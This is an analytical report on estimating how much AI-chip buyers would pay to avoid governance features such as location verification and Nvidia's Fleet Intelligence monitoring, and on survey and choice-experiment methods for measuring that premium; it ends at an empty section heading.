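# Estimating what buyers would pay to avoid governance features on AI chips

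## What is being measured, on which chips and for which buyers

AI chips are processors designed for training and running AI models. Most of those discussed here are graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia designs for data centres. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved them there, mostly through companies in third countries. This smuggling has led lawmakers, and more recently Nvidia, to turn to governance features, which are functions in a chip, its firmware or its required software that let an outside party verify, limit or record the chip's location or use.

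Some buyers may dislike a governance feature enough to pay more for a chip without it, or to accept a worse one. The methods below try to estimate how much more they would pay. Nobody appears to have measured this directly, so an estimate has to rely on techniques, and much of the evidence, from research on comparable goods.

### Three features, at different stages

Location verification checks that a chip is in or near its declared place. The favoured method relies on timing, because GPS signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. As Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a trusted "landmark" server at a known site sends a signal, the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than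 light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would rule out Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, without revealing which building the chip is in. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, but no worldwide network of landmark servers exists for this purpose.

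Workload metering means recording how much computation a chip performs, or what kind, so that someone else can check it. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the third of four ratings from deployable to speculative. Engineers made the existing counters for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware interface can reach them, so they are the weak point. One proposed replacement would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each holding a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation. Another would seal a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it would monitor everything that passes in and out of the AI chip. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years,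 and that such chips would take four more years to spread. Cruder metering from outside the chip is possible today, since cloud companies already log chip-hours and power for billing.

Offline licensing, which is still a proposal, would let an outside party limit a chip as well as watch it. The chip would need a periodically renewed digital licence to run at full performance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this as something governments might want in future, if the risks from AI came to warrant it or for dealings with less trusted parties. Infobae reported that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat in the House of Representatives, plans a bill for 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify its licence before going online. What a buyer would pay to avoid licensing is a poor guide to what the same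 buyer would pay to avoid a location check, because a lapsed licence, unlike a failed location check, can cripple a working machine.

### Fleet Intelligence

The closest thing to a governance feature in commercial use is Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia monitoring service. When Nvidia introduced it in December 2025, it was an optional program that customers could install to spot overheating, failing parts and wasted capacity. The company stressed that the software could read data from a GPU but not change its settings, and that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

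The service became generally available in May 2026, at no charge. It covers the Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of data-centre chip. Nvidia says attestation, the cryptographic check that a GPU is genuine and its firmware unaltered, works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On Hopper machines the service relies on unverified reports from the host computer, so Hopper buyers face a slightly different feature from buyers of the newer chips.

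Nvidia's *Data collection rationale* lists everything the program collects. Once per machine, or whenever something changes, the program records the serial number and unique identifier of each GPU, the host name, the private and public internet addresses, and details of drivers, firmware, disks and network cards. It then continuously sends measurements of clock speeds, temperatures, memory use, errors, power draw, total energy, and the share of cycles in which the tensor cores (the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI) are busy. The list does not include model weights, training data or user prompts. The measurements come close to workload metering because they show how heavily a GPU is being used and at what numerical precision, but they don't provide a certified count of operations.

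It is unclear how Fleet Intelligence locates chips. The list has no field for location and no measurement of network delay. A public internet address gives a rough idea of where a machine is. The dashboard's "compute zones" do not establish location either, because Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* shows machines as unassigned until the operator groups them. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes software that estimates position from telemetry and network latency, and Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could determine which country a chip was in. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia has not explained how it will check location during audits. This uncertainty is a problem for surveys, because buyers asked about "Fleet Intelligence" will answer based on what each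 of them imagines it does.

In November 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to sign up for the tool if they wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. The tool was still voluntary elsewhere, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing capacity) outside the United States to use it. The stated purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Protecting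 US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, disclosed no penalties, so it is too early to look for an effect on prices.

### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia acted under pressure from Congress. The original text of the Chip Security Act, from May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026. By November the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

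As of early December 2026, it is close to becoming law. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the final defence package, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to release the text and pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century.

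Eastland writes that the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. That wording allows alternatives to location tracking. Infobae, drawing on MIT Technology Review, lists site inspections, sworn company statements and signals from the chip as acceptable ways to comply. A buyer who could comply with a sworn statement would own a chip with no governance feature, and would have little reason to pay for an ungoverned one. The Act also would not let anyone switch off a chip that turned up in the wrong country.

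The Act and Nvidia's own rule both affect buyers outside the United States. These buyers are mainly neoclouds, but they also include governments, universities, ordinary companies with their own machines, and some firms that exist to pass the chips on to others.

### Defining willingness to pay to avoid

Suppose a governed chip sells at price *p*. A buyer's willingness to pay to avoid the feature is the amount *w* at which that buyer is indifferent between the governed chip at *p* and an otherwise identical ungoverned chip at *p* + *w*. If the governed chip is worth *G* dollars to the buyer and the ungoverned one *U* dollars, indifference means

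*U* − (*p* + *w*) = *G* − *p*, and so *w* = *U* − *G*.

As an invented example, if a chip sells for $30,000 and is worth $40,000 to a buyer without the governance feature and $38,500 with it, *w* is $1,500, or 5% of the price. The two chips must be otherwise identical. A Huawei processor has no American governance feature, but it also differs in speed, software and supply, so what a buyer gives up by using one is not *w*.

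The formula needs a correction for buyers who would not take the governed chip at the list price. At a list price of $30,000, a buyer might value the ungoverned chip at $40,000 but the governed chip at only $28,000. The gap between the two values is $12,000, but this buyer would pay at most $10,000 extra, because beyond that the ungoverned chip would cost more than it is worth to them and they would rather buy neither. The largest premium the most hostile buyers would accept therefore depends on the list price as well as on how much they hate the feature.

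A related quantity is the discount *d* that would make a buyer as willing to take the governed chip as the ungoverned one at price *p*. In the simple arithmetic above, *d* equals *w*. They often differ in practice, because a buyer needs money to pay a premium but not to refuse a chip, and because people commonly ask more to give up something they regard as theirs than they would pay to obtain it. If a defence ministry would refuse a governed chip even for free, no discount up to the full price is enough, but its *w* is finite because its budget is. The right measure depends on which chip is the default. Where a mandate covers every exported chip, the governed chip is the starting point and *w* is the right measure. In early 2026, Fleet Intelligence was optional for operators, so *d* described their choice better. An analyst who asks buyers for *d* and reports it as *w* will probably overstate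 their resistance.

Both are net figures. If *c* is the value a buyer places on avoiding the feature's drawbacks and *b* is the value the buyer places on its benefits, then *w* = *c* − *b*. The benefits can be substantial. Operators of large clusters want to know which GPUs are about to fail, and monitoring can help them find out. O'Gara and colleagues note that location verification would give owners a cheap way to prove that they still have their chips, which could persuade regulators to keep approving sales to countries that are neither allies nor adversaries. A Malaysian neocloud might value the drawbacks at $900 a chip, the monitoring at $300 and quicker export approval at $800. Its *w* would then be −$200 a chip, meaning that it would pay to have the feature.

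However, some of these gains do not come from the feature itself. According to Nvidia's documentation, the Fleet Intelligence program has an offline mode that writes its measurements to local files, so an operator can get much of the monitoring without reporting to anyone. Counting that monitoring as a benefit of the reporting requirement therefore makes the estimate of *w* too low. Preferred access to scarce chips is also separate from the feature, because Nvidia grants it as a commercial reward for partner status and could withdraw it. Anyone who publishes a figure for *w* should state which of these gains it includes.

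Operators presumably enrolled most of the 100,000 GPUs under Fleet Intelligence while doing so was optional and free, which implies that they had a *w* of zero or less for the tool as it then was. This first piece of evidence is weak because there is no count of operators who considered the tool and declined, and because none of those who enrolled had yet heard that audits would follow.

### Four motives

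Two buyers with the same *w* may have quite different reasons for it.

A buyer has an evasion motive if it wants to avoid a feature because the feature would expose or prevent a use, user or location that the controls forbid. For example, a trading company in Malaysia might order servers for a local data centre, relabel them and ship them to China, a pattern that Grunewald describes as typical. A reliable location check would end its business, so its *w* could approach its entire margin on the resale. In 2026 US prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The alleged scheme involved dummy server shells, which may get past a visiting inspector but cannot answer a cryptographic challenge.

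Buyers with the privacy motive have lawful secrets to protect. A French AI developer training an unreleased model on its own cluster, for example, might worry that power draw and tensor-core activity show when a big training run started and how long it lasted, even though they do not disclose the model. This worry has some technical basis. Ansari cites classifiers that distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power consumption, network bandwidth and memory bandwidth. Fleet Intelligence collects similar data, and Nvidia also supplies the developer's competitors.

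A national computing centre might object on grounds of sovereignty even if its machines hold nothing confidential. The feature gives a foreign company a live inventory of public infrastructure and a foreign agency the means to audit it. Offline licensing would add the power to shut that infrastructure down. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, a reaction that Transformer connects with the American tracking proposals.

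The last group of buyers has an operational motive. They want to avoid the cost, paperwork, security flaws and outages they expect from governance features. A hospital group with a small cluster, for example, has to review and patch any program that connects to an outside server, and it gains little from fleet-wide dashboards. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way into its chips (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). This security argument is much stronger against licensing than against Fleet Intelligence, which cannot change a machine's settings and, by Nvidia's figures, uses less than 1% of the processor's time.

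These motives are hard to tell apart because a single buyer can hold several at once, and a smuggler has good reason to claim a respectable one.

### Why the number matters

The dispute over the Chip Security Act is largely about the sign of *w* among lawful foreign buyers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposes the bill. It warned that hurried legislation on "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine trust in American chips abroad. If that is right, lawful buyers have a positive *w* and some of them will leave. Six companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology told congressional leaders the opposite in June 2026. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) describes their letter, which predicted "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions"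 and access to new markets. In effect, they claim that *w* is negative once buyers count the benefits. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since GeoComply, one of the six, sells location checks and the association represents firms that would have to carry out the mandate.

The technical part of the association's objection has weakened. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet the bill's requirements, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia has since announced its own tracking requirement. It is still unclear how customers will respond, and Perlo reports no measured estimate of this from either side.

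Existing estimates cover the cost of building the mechanism. Researchers at Grunewald's institute think that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and that the landmark network would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. These sums are small for the industry. Nvidia took $2.4 billion from sales of its less advanced chips to the China region in a single quarter of 2026. If the mandate turns out to be expensive, most of the expense will come from buyers' dislike of the feature. As an illustration, if lawful foreign buyers took a million governed chips a year and would pay $300 per chip to avoid the feature (1% of a $30,000 price), the burden on them would be $300 million a year, at least 24 times the running cost of the servers. A smuggler's willingness to pay the same $300 would not count against the policy,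 because the policy is meant to frustrate smugglers. No published study appears to have measured *w* for either group, for location verification, workload metering or offline licensing.

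## Asking buyers directly how much more they would pay

The simplest way to estimate *w* is to ask AI chip buyers. Their answers are stated-preference evidence, meaning evidence of what people say they would choose or pay. Economists have asked such questions for decades, mostly to value things without a market price, such as clean air.

### Three forms of the question

However the question is asked, it has to describe the feature precisely, because buyers have different ideas of what a product like Fleet Intelligence does. It might begin: "Your company is about to buy 64 GPUs at $30,000 each. The maker also sells a version that is identical except that it never reports which country it is in."

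The researcher can then ask an open-ended question: "What is the most your company would pay per chip for the second version?" This yields a number for each buyer who answers, but few buyers will have thought about this before. Many will enter zero or skip the question, and a handful will enter huge sums that dominate the average.

Questions that offer price bands, such as "up to 5%" or "5 to 10%", are easier to answer, but the bands also give buyers an idea of what a normal answer looks like. Buyers with no firm view tend to pick something in the middle, so the same people can give quite different answers when the list stops at 10% than when it stops at 50%.

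In the third form, the researcher shows each respondent one price, drawn at random from a list, and asks whether they would pay it, yes or no. This is closest to a real purchase, where the seller sets the price and the buyer decides whether to accept it. But each answer gives little information, so the method needs many respondents.

In a hypothetical survey, a researcher randomly divides 500 buyers into five groups of 100 and asks each group about a different extra price.

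| Extra price per chip | Buyers who say yes, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| $150 | 60 |
| $300 | 45 |
| $600 | 30 |
| $1,500 | 12 |
| $3,000 | 4 |

Each share estimates the proportion of buyers whose *w* is at least that price, so the five points trace a demand curve for the ungoverned version. The median *w* is the price at which the curve crosses 50%, which is $250 if we draw a straight line between the first two points.

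A cautious estimate of the average credits each buyer with only the highest listed price they would accept. That gives $150 to 15% of buyers (60 minus 45), $300 to another 15%, $600 to 18%, $1,500 to 8%, $3,000 to 4% and nothing to the other 40%. The average is $416, and the 4% at the top account for almost 30% of it. We can't tell from these answers whether those buyers would stop at $3,000 or pay as much as $10,000.

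The zero for the other 40% is also a guess. Some lawful buyers may have a negative *w* because the feature speeds up their export approvals. If everyone in that 40% would pay $200 to have the feature, the average falls to $336. A survey that offers only the ungoverned chip at a surcharge cannot detect this, so some respondents should be offered the governed chip at a surcharge instead.

With 100 buyers per price, the share measured at each price has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, and it could be hard to find 500 suitable buyers outside the United States. A hospital with eight GPUs also counts as much in the survey as a neocloud with 50,000, so to estimate the total burden of a mandate, the researcher would have to weight the answers by the number of chips each respondent buys.

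### What firms say about sovereign clouds

No published survey of AI chip buyers appears to include such a question. The closest business evidence concerns "sovereign" clouds, rented computing services whose providers promise to keep customers' data under local control and out of reach of foreign authorities. A firm that pays extra for one is paying to avoid foreign access, a motive similar to the sovereignty motive and, in part, the privacy motive.

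Two German surveys from 2025 seem to contradict each other. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, surveyed 604 companies with at least 20 employees. Only 7% would pay 10 to 20% more for a local cloud, according to heise online's *Cloud*, and 65% would accept none of the drawbacks listed. KPMG's *Cloud Monitor 2025* (2025) covers 509 companies that already use cloud services and have at least 50 employees. In that survey, 44% chose a surcharge of "up to 20%".

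The gap is wider than those two figures suggest, because KPMG's respondents each chose one band and the 44% counts only those who chose 10 to 20%. Another 10% chose more than 30%, and 22% chose up to 10%. KPMG counts 98% as willing to pay something, so the remaining 22% or so must have chosen 20 to 30%. In total, about 76% of KPMG's respondents chose a band above 10%, compared with the 7% in Bitkom's survey who accepted a price 10 to 20% higher.

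Much of this probably comes from the questionnaires. KPMG asked what surcharge respondents considered "appropriate" for a sovereign cloud. A manager can think 15% is a fair price for a better product without planning to buy it. Four of the five answer bands were positive amounts, which implied that a surcharge was normal.

Bitkom asked companies whether they would be willing to use a cloud service that processes their data only in Germany and protects it from foreign access, even if the service had drawbacks. The interviewers listed four: a longer wait for new functions, worse service or usability, missing functions, and a price about 10 to 20% higher. Respondents could accept several or reject them all. A company willing to pay only 5% more could not say so. Because the higher price was just one drawback on the list, some respondents who chose a different one may also have had no strong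 objection to the price.

The samples differ too. Bitkom weights its results to match the official register of companies, in which small firms far outnumber large ones. Nearly half of KPMG's respondents worked for companies with 5,000 employees or more, and KPMG acknowledges that large companies are over-represented. Large firms have more confidential data and bigger budgets, so they may be willing to pay more. The published results do not break the surcharge down by company size, so they do not show how much of the gap this explains.

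KPMG's sample is arguably closer to the buyers of AI chips, since few firms with 20 employees buy data-centre GPUs. But Bitkom's question is better, because it is at least about using a service at a price.

Bitkom repeated its question by telephone in spring 2026, this time with 603 companies. Bitkom's *Cloud Report 2026* (2026) shows that the share willing to pay 10 to 20% more rose from 7% to 12%, while the share that would accept no drawbacks fell from 65% to 58%. The rise is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. Politics is a likely cause, since the share of cloud users who felt that US policy was forcing them to rethink their cloud strategy rose from 50% to 64% in the same year.

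More companies would accept a delay than a higher price. In 2026, 25% were prepared to wait longer for new functions, double the share a year earlier. If chip buyers are similar, some would rather accept an older or slower ungoverned chip than pay extra for an ungoverned one, and a survey limited to questions about money would measure only part of their resistance.

The same survey shows that companies may not act on a preference they state when no price is attached. In 2026, 91% of companies said they would prefer a German cloud provider and 8% an American one, yet 71% were using American providers. This is partly due to a lack of alternatives, as 43% saw no European equivalent for their needs. But an analyst who took the 91% as a measure of demand would badly overestimate it.

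Two other surveys from outside Germany's trade press are less informative than their headlines suggest. GSMA Intelligence's *Tech sovereignty moves up the agenda* reports that enterprises would pay 13% more on average for sovereign technology, but only subscribers can see the sample and the wording. The average alone is also a poor guide to demand, because it would be the same if every firm would pay 13% more or if one firm in five would pay 65% more and the rest nothing extra. For comparison, KPMG's results average about 17%, using the midpoint of each band and 35% for the top one.

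*Europe's Race to Tech Readiness* (Kirschniak, Rulf and colleagues, 2026) reports on 555 telephone interviews that the Boston Consulting Group and Statista conducted with executives and senior managers in 12 European countries. The interviewers did not ask what price premium companies would pay. Among German companies, 43% said they were investing to reduce their dependence on technology providers from outside Europe, and another 36% were planning to. The interviewers asked these firms what share of their IT budget they would spend on this, but a budget share is a poor substitute for a premium, because a company could spend 20% of its budget on European services that cost the same as American ones.

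The sponsors all stand to gain from a large reported premium. KPMG and the Boston Consulting Group advise companies on technology strategy, and GSMA Intelligence belongs to the mobile operators' trade body, some of whose members sell sovereign services. That doesn't make their figures wrong, but it is a reason to check what each survey asked before relying on its result.

### The Delos premium

Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, provides one of the few prices that can be compared with these answers. It runs Microsoft's cloud software for German public authorities. The service is meant to keep American authorities from accessing the data and to keep working for a time if Microsoft's support stops. In late 2024 Georg Sebald, a member of its management board, said he expected the services to cost 15% more on average than in Microsoft's ordinary cloud. According to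 heise online's *Delos*, he was aiming for closer to 10% and did not want the figure to reach 20%.

Later articles give similar figures. *Sovereignty With a Price Premium* (Hackmann, 2025) puts the surcharge at about 15%. An article in cloudmagazin (2026) puts it at 10 to 20% and says that Delos has been in production since January 2026. These figures may repeat Sebald's forecast, so they are weak evidence of what customers now pay.

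The figure happens to match the 10 to 20% in Bitkom's question. If private firms could buy Delos for 15% more, KPMG's results would suggest that a majority might consider it, and Bitkom's that about one in eight would. The limited evidence on public buyers points towards the lower share. When Sebald spoke, at least six of Germany's 16 states were planning to use Microsoft's cheaper public cloud. Hackmann, an industry analyst, doubted that many companies would pay such a premium, especially if the political situation eased.

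However, the Delos premium is an asking price. According to heise online, it reflects the extra work of meeting federal requirements and the small number of customers. The package is worth at least the extra 15% to an authority that pays it and less to one that refuses, but we can't tell from the premium how many authorities would pay.

Delos and Microsoft's public cloud also differ in more than sovereignty. Delos planned to start without some functions, including special hardware for AI, so a state that stayed with Microsoft may have done so to get those functions. Deutsche Telekom's *Telekom brings sovereign cloud infrastructure to German public administration* (2026) raises the opposite problem. In it, the head of its subsidiary T-Systems claims that T-Systems' sovereign cloud already matches the large American providers on price, but he expects it to match them on functions only by the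 end of 2026. If he is right, customers until then give up some functions in exchange for sovereignty, and the price gap of zero doesn't include that loss.

To apply these percentages to chips, an analyst has to convert them from a share of the service's price to a share of the chips' price. If chips make up half the cost of a cloud service, paying 10% more for the service is equivalent to paying 20% more for the chips, or $6,000 on a $30,000 GPU. Buyers would probably pay much less than that to avoid a location check, since customers of a sovereign cloud are paying to protect their data and a location check reveals only roughly where a machine is. Offline licensing may be a closer match because, like a foreign-run cloud, it carries the risk that someone abroad could cut off the service.

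### Hypothetical bias

People often say they would pay more for something than they actually do. Economists call this difference hypothetical bias. KPMG says of its own figures that it remains to be seen whether the stated willingness to pay will turn into real spending.

Experiments can measure the bias by asking one group a hypothetical question and making a real offer to another group or to the same people. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) collected 83 such comparisons from 28 studies. In the median comparison, the hypothetical value was 1.35 times the real one. The mean ratio was higher, at 2.60, because a minority of studies found very large overstatement. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) used a much larger collection and found a median ratio of about 1.4.

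In the invented chip survey, dividing by the median ratio of 1.35 would cut the average from $416 to $308, and dividing by the mean ratio would cut it to $160. Neither correction is reliable, because most of the underlying studies dealt with students, consumers or households, who were often valuing cheap goods or environmental projects. A company's head of IT may know the market far better than a consumer, but may also name a price that the finance department would refuse to pay. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more.

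One of several remedies is a short script, known as "cheap talk", that warns respondents about the bias before they answer and asks them to imagine really paying. Its record is mixed. In the most relevant study, *Do Explicit Warnings Eliminate the Hypothetical Bias in Elicitation Procedures?* (2001), John List tried such a warning in auctions of sports cards. It removed the bias among ordinary collectors but not among professional dealers. Procurement officers are presumably more like the dealers, so the warning may not work on them.

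Another remedy is to ask everyone who says yes how sure they are, and to count only the confident answers. *Eliciting Willingness to Pay Without Bias* (Blumenschein, Blomquist and colleagues, 2008) compared hypothetical and real purchases of a diabetes management programme. A cheap-talk script made little difference, but counting only those who were "definitely sure" brought the hypothetical answers into line with real purchases. In the chip example, if only 30 of the 45 buyers who accepted $300 were definitely sure, the researcher would record 30% instead of 45%.

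This looks like the best of the simple corrections, but the right cut-off varies from study to study, and researchers find it by comparing survey answers with real sales. They can't do that here because there are no sales of governed and ungoverned chips that are otherwise identical. If the cut-off is too strict, the survey will understate what buyers would pay.

Researchers can also give the answers real consequences, either by telling respondents that the results may influence a decision or by carrying out some of the choices. Selling an ungoverned chip would be difficult under a mandate, but a cloud company could offer customers a small rebate on hours rented from machines enrolled in Fleet Intelligence and see who takes it. This would replace a guess about *d*, the discount that customers need, with evidence from real transactions, though only for renters, who are less exposed to the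 tool than owners are.

### Firms that expect a mandate

Telling respondents that their answers matter creates a new problem when the subject is regulation. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, argue that people who think a survey may affect something they care about will answer in whatever way gets them the result they want. If they can gain by lying, believing that the survey counts makes their answers less truthful.

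Suppose a neocloud in Singapore has a true *w* of $300 per chip and learns that officials will use a survey to decide how broadly to apply a location-verification rule. If it answers $3,000, it raises the average and makes the rule look more expensive. It risks nothing by doing so, because nobody will ask it to pay $3,000. Unlike ordinary hypothetical bias, this overstatement is deliberate, so a warning script is unlikely to help. A firm with an interest in the outcome may also say it is "definitely sure" of its answer.

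Asking about a single stated price limits how much a few such firms can distort the results, because the most they can do is say yes. If the question asks for an open amount, they can exaggerate without limit. Suppose that 10% of the buyers in the example would say yes to any price to oppose the rule. The average then rises from $416 to $674, while the median rises only from $250 to about $311. The median is therefore much safer to publish, but it cannot be multiplied by the number of chips to give the total burden of a mandate. That calculation requires the average, which strategic answers distort more.

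One check is to include a premium that almost no lawful operator would accept, such as an extra $15,000 on a $30,000 chip. If 10% of buyers still say yes, they either are protesting or have an exceptional reason to avoid the feature. Researchers cannot tell which from this check, and a smuggler who answered honestly would also be among the 10%.

Some firms have an incentive to understate *w* instead. A buyer may think that Nvidia will use the survey to set the price of an ungoverned version, and a neocloud that hopes for quicker export approvals may want to look cooperative. In December 2026, with the Chip Security Act close to passing and Nvidia about to require its tool of all foreign neoclouds, overstatement seems the more likely problem among firms that would rather avoid such requirements. A researcher can weaken the incentive to misstate *w* by keeping the survey separate from any pending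 decision, but if respondents think their answers won't affect anything, the ordinary hypothetical bias returns.

### The starting position

How much people value privacy also depends on whether they think they already have it. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) showed this by offering gift cards to shoppers at a mall. One was an anonymous $10 card. The other was worth $12, but the researchers could link purchases made with it to the shopper's name.

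Some shoppers received the anonymous card first and could exchange it for the $12 card, which was worth $2 more. About 52% kept the anonymous card, so $2 was not enough to get them to give up their anonymity. Others received the $12 card first and could exchange it for the anonymous one. Only about 10% did, so few were willing to pay $2 for anonymity. Both groups were choosing between the same two cards. Among shoppers who started with neither card, 42% chose the anonymous card when the researchers described it first, and 27% when they described it second.

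These are the quantities *d* and *w* from the definition of willingness to pay. The first group was asked about a discount and the second about a premium, and the share that valued privacy at $2 or more differed by a factor of five. A $2 choice at a shopping mall is very different from a purchase of several million dollars, and List's later work with card traders suggests that market experience reduces effects of this kind. Still, a procurement team may well see a monitoring requirement as a loss if its current machines are not monitored.

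A foreign neocloud could therefore give a much lower figure once Nvidia's requirement makes the monitored chip the normal one, even if it has learned nothing new about the tool. To estimate the cost of a mandate, the researcher should describe the governed chip as the standard product and ask what the firm would pay for one without the governance features. Opponents of a mandate have a reason to ask instead how much compensation the firm would want for accepting the governed chip, since the answer would probably be higher.

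### Reasons that respondents give

Bitkom's question about a German cloud combined data processing within Germany with protection from foreign access, so the price a company accepted doesn't show whether it wanted to guard trade secrets, reduce its dependence on the United States, or both. In a separate question in Bitkom's 2026 survey, companies were asked what they absolutely required of a cloud provider. 87% named protection against unauthorised access by the provider itself, and 61% named the provider's country of origin. Privacy seems to matter more to these firms, but neither answer shows how much they would pay.

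The reasons that surveys list for respondents to choose from are often too broad to be useful. Kirschniak and colleagues let executives choose two statements about their spending on technological sovereignty, and report that 74% described it as a precaution, for example against geopolitical or regulatory risks, and 42% as a matter of compliance. A company afraid of losing service in a trade dispute and one afraid of a fine could both choose "precaution", although the first has a sovereignty motive and the second has a motive closer to an operational one.

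The executives' explanations are more informative. One described a plan to manage the company's own encryption keys so that its technology providers could not read its data, which is plainly a privacy motive. Another said the company was moving important software to European clouds because it feared both that someone might block its systems and that someone might get at its customers' data. The first fear is about sovereignty and the second is about privacy, but the executive did not indicate how much each contributed.

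A second price question can help separate a buyer's possible reasons for objecting. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $300 to avoid a location check and says the reason is American access to the reports. The interviewer can then ask whether the buyer would still pay $300 to avoid the check if the reports went only to an auditor in the buyer's own country. A "no" supports the stated reason, while a "yes" suggests that the buyer dislikes the reporting itself, perhaps because of confidentiality or the work involved. Choice experiments extend this idea by varying several features at once.

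The follow-up works best for buyers who have no reason to hide their motive. A reseller that ships chips to China can also say it worries about American access, and it would have to refuse the local auditor too if the auditor checked locations honestly. Its answers would then match those of a lawful company that wants to keep its operations confidential.

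## Choice experiments with procurement officers

In a choice experiment, often called conjoint analysis, respondents choose repeatedly between complete products whose features and prices the researcher varies. The researcher infers from their choices how much each feature matters to them. Firms can exaggerate less easily than when asked directly about a surcharge, because the purpose of the questions is less obvious. Respondents also weigh the governance feature against speed, delivery and price, which is closer to how real buyers decide than judging the feature in isolation.

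Direct questions and choice experiments can give different results. Tukiainen, Blesse and colleagues (2023) surveyed 933 public procurement officials in Finland and Germany for *What Are the Priorities of Bureaucrats?* When asked directly, the officials said that high quality mattered most. But when they chose between pairs of tender results, the winning supplier's past record influenced them more than the promised quality did.

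### Designing the survey

The researcher starts with a list of attributes and the values, or levels, that each can take. For AI chips it might look like this:

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Price per chip | $30,000, or 5%, 10% or 20% more |
| Training speed | Same as the best chip available, 10% slower, 25% slower |
| Delivery time | 1, 4 or 9 months |
| Technical support | From the chipmaker, from a reseller |
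| Governance feature | None, location verification, workload metering |

Only the last attribute is of direct interest, but the others make the choice realistic and help isolate the feature's effect. A price gap like the Delos premium reflects several differences at once, but in an experiment the researcher can combine any governance feature with any speed, delivery time or level of support. The questionnaire should also state that the chips are otherwise identical and describe what each feature reports, how often and to whom. A standard design keeps that description fixed, for example as a daily report to the chipmaker.

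The price levels are easy to get wrong. If the highest surcharge is 5% and many buyers still choose the ungoverned chip, the data can't show the most they would pay. Goebel, Reuter and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid this problem in *Purchasing Managers’ Willingness to Pay for Attributes that Constitute Sustainability*, which studied whether purchasing managers in Germany would pay more for suppliers that could prove they met standards on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Four experts helped them settle on a realistic order, worth €800,000, for a strategically important product from a new supplier in an emerging market. The researchers then asked 18 purchasing managers what premium they would pay for such proof. Most named a figure between 0 and 2% and a few named about 5%, so the main survey used premiums of 0, 1, 2 and 5%.

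The managers in that study could pay for checks on a supplier, whereas chip buyers might pay to avoid checks on themselves. The study is still a useful model because it shows how a choice experiment works with professional buyers.

The levels in the chip table allow 216 different chips and 23,220 different pairs. Software picks a small set of pairs, perhaps 80, in which the attributes vary independently enough to separate their effects. Each respondent then sees about a dozen of them. One might look like this:

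| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $30,000 | $33,000 |
| Training speed | Same as the best available | Same as the best available |
| Delivery time | 4 months | 1 month |
| Technical support | Chipmaker | Chipmaker |
| Governance feature | Location verification | None |

The respondent can choose A, B or neither. Without the "neither" option, a buyer who would rather keep the old machines would have to pick a chip, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the buyer accepts its price. Goebel and colleagues gave each manager 16 such tasks, each with three suppliers and a "none" option.

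Procurement officers are harder to recruit than consumers. Goebel and colleagues emailed 286 purchasing professionals who had taken training courses, then telephoned them and stayed on the line for the 45 to 60 minutes the survey took. Of these, 59 took part, about 20%. To check whether the sample was large enough, they used a common rule of thumb. They multiplied the number of respondents by the number of tasks and the number of options per task, then divided by the largest number of levels of any attribute. The result should be at least 500, and theirs was 708.

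By the same rule, a chip survey with 12 tasks, two chips in each and four price levels would need 84 respondents. At a 20% response rate, the researcher would have to contact about 420 buyers, and there may not be that many. The rule is also lenient, because it treats 12 answers from one officer as equivalent to one answer from each of 12 officers.

### From choices to a price

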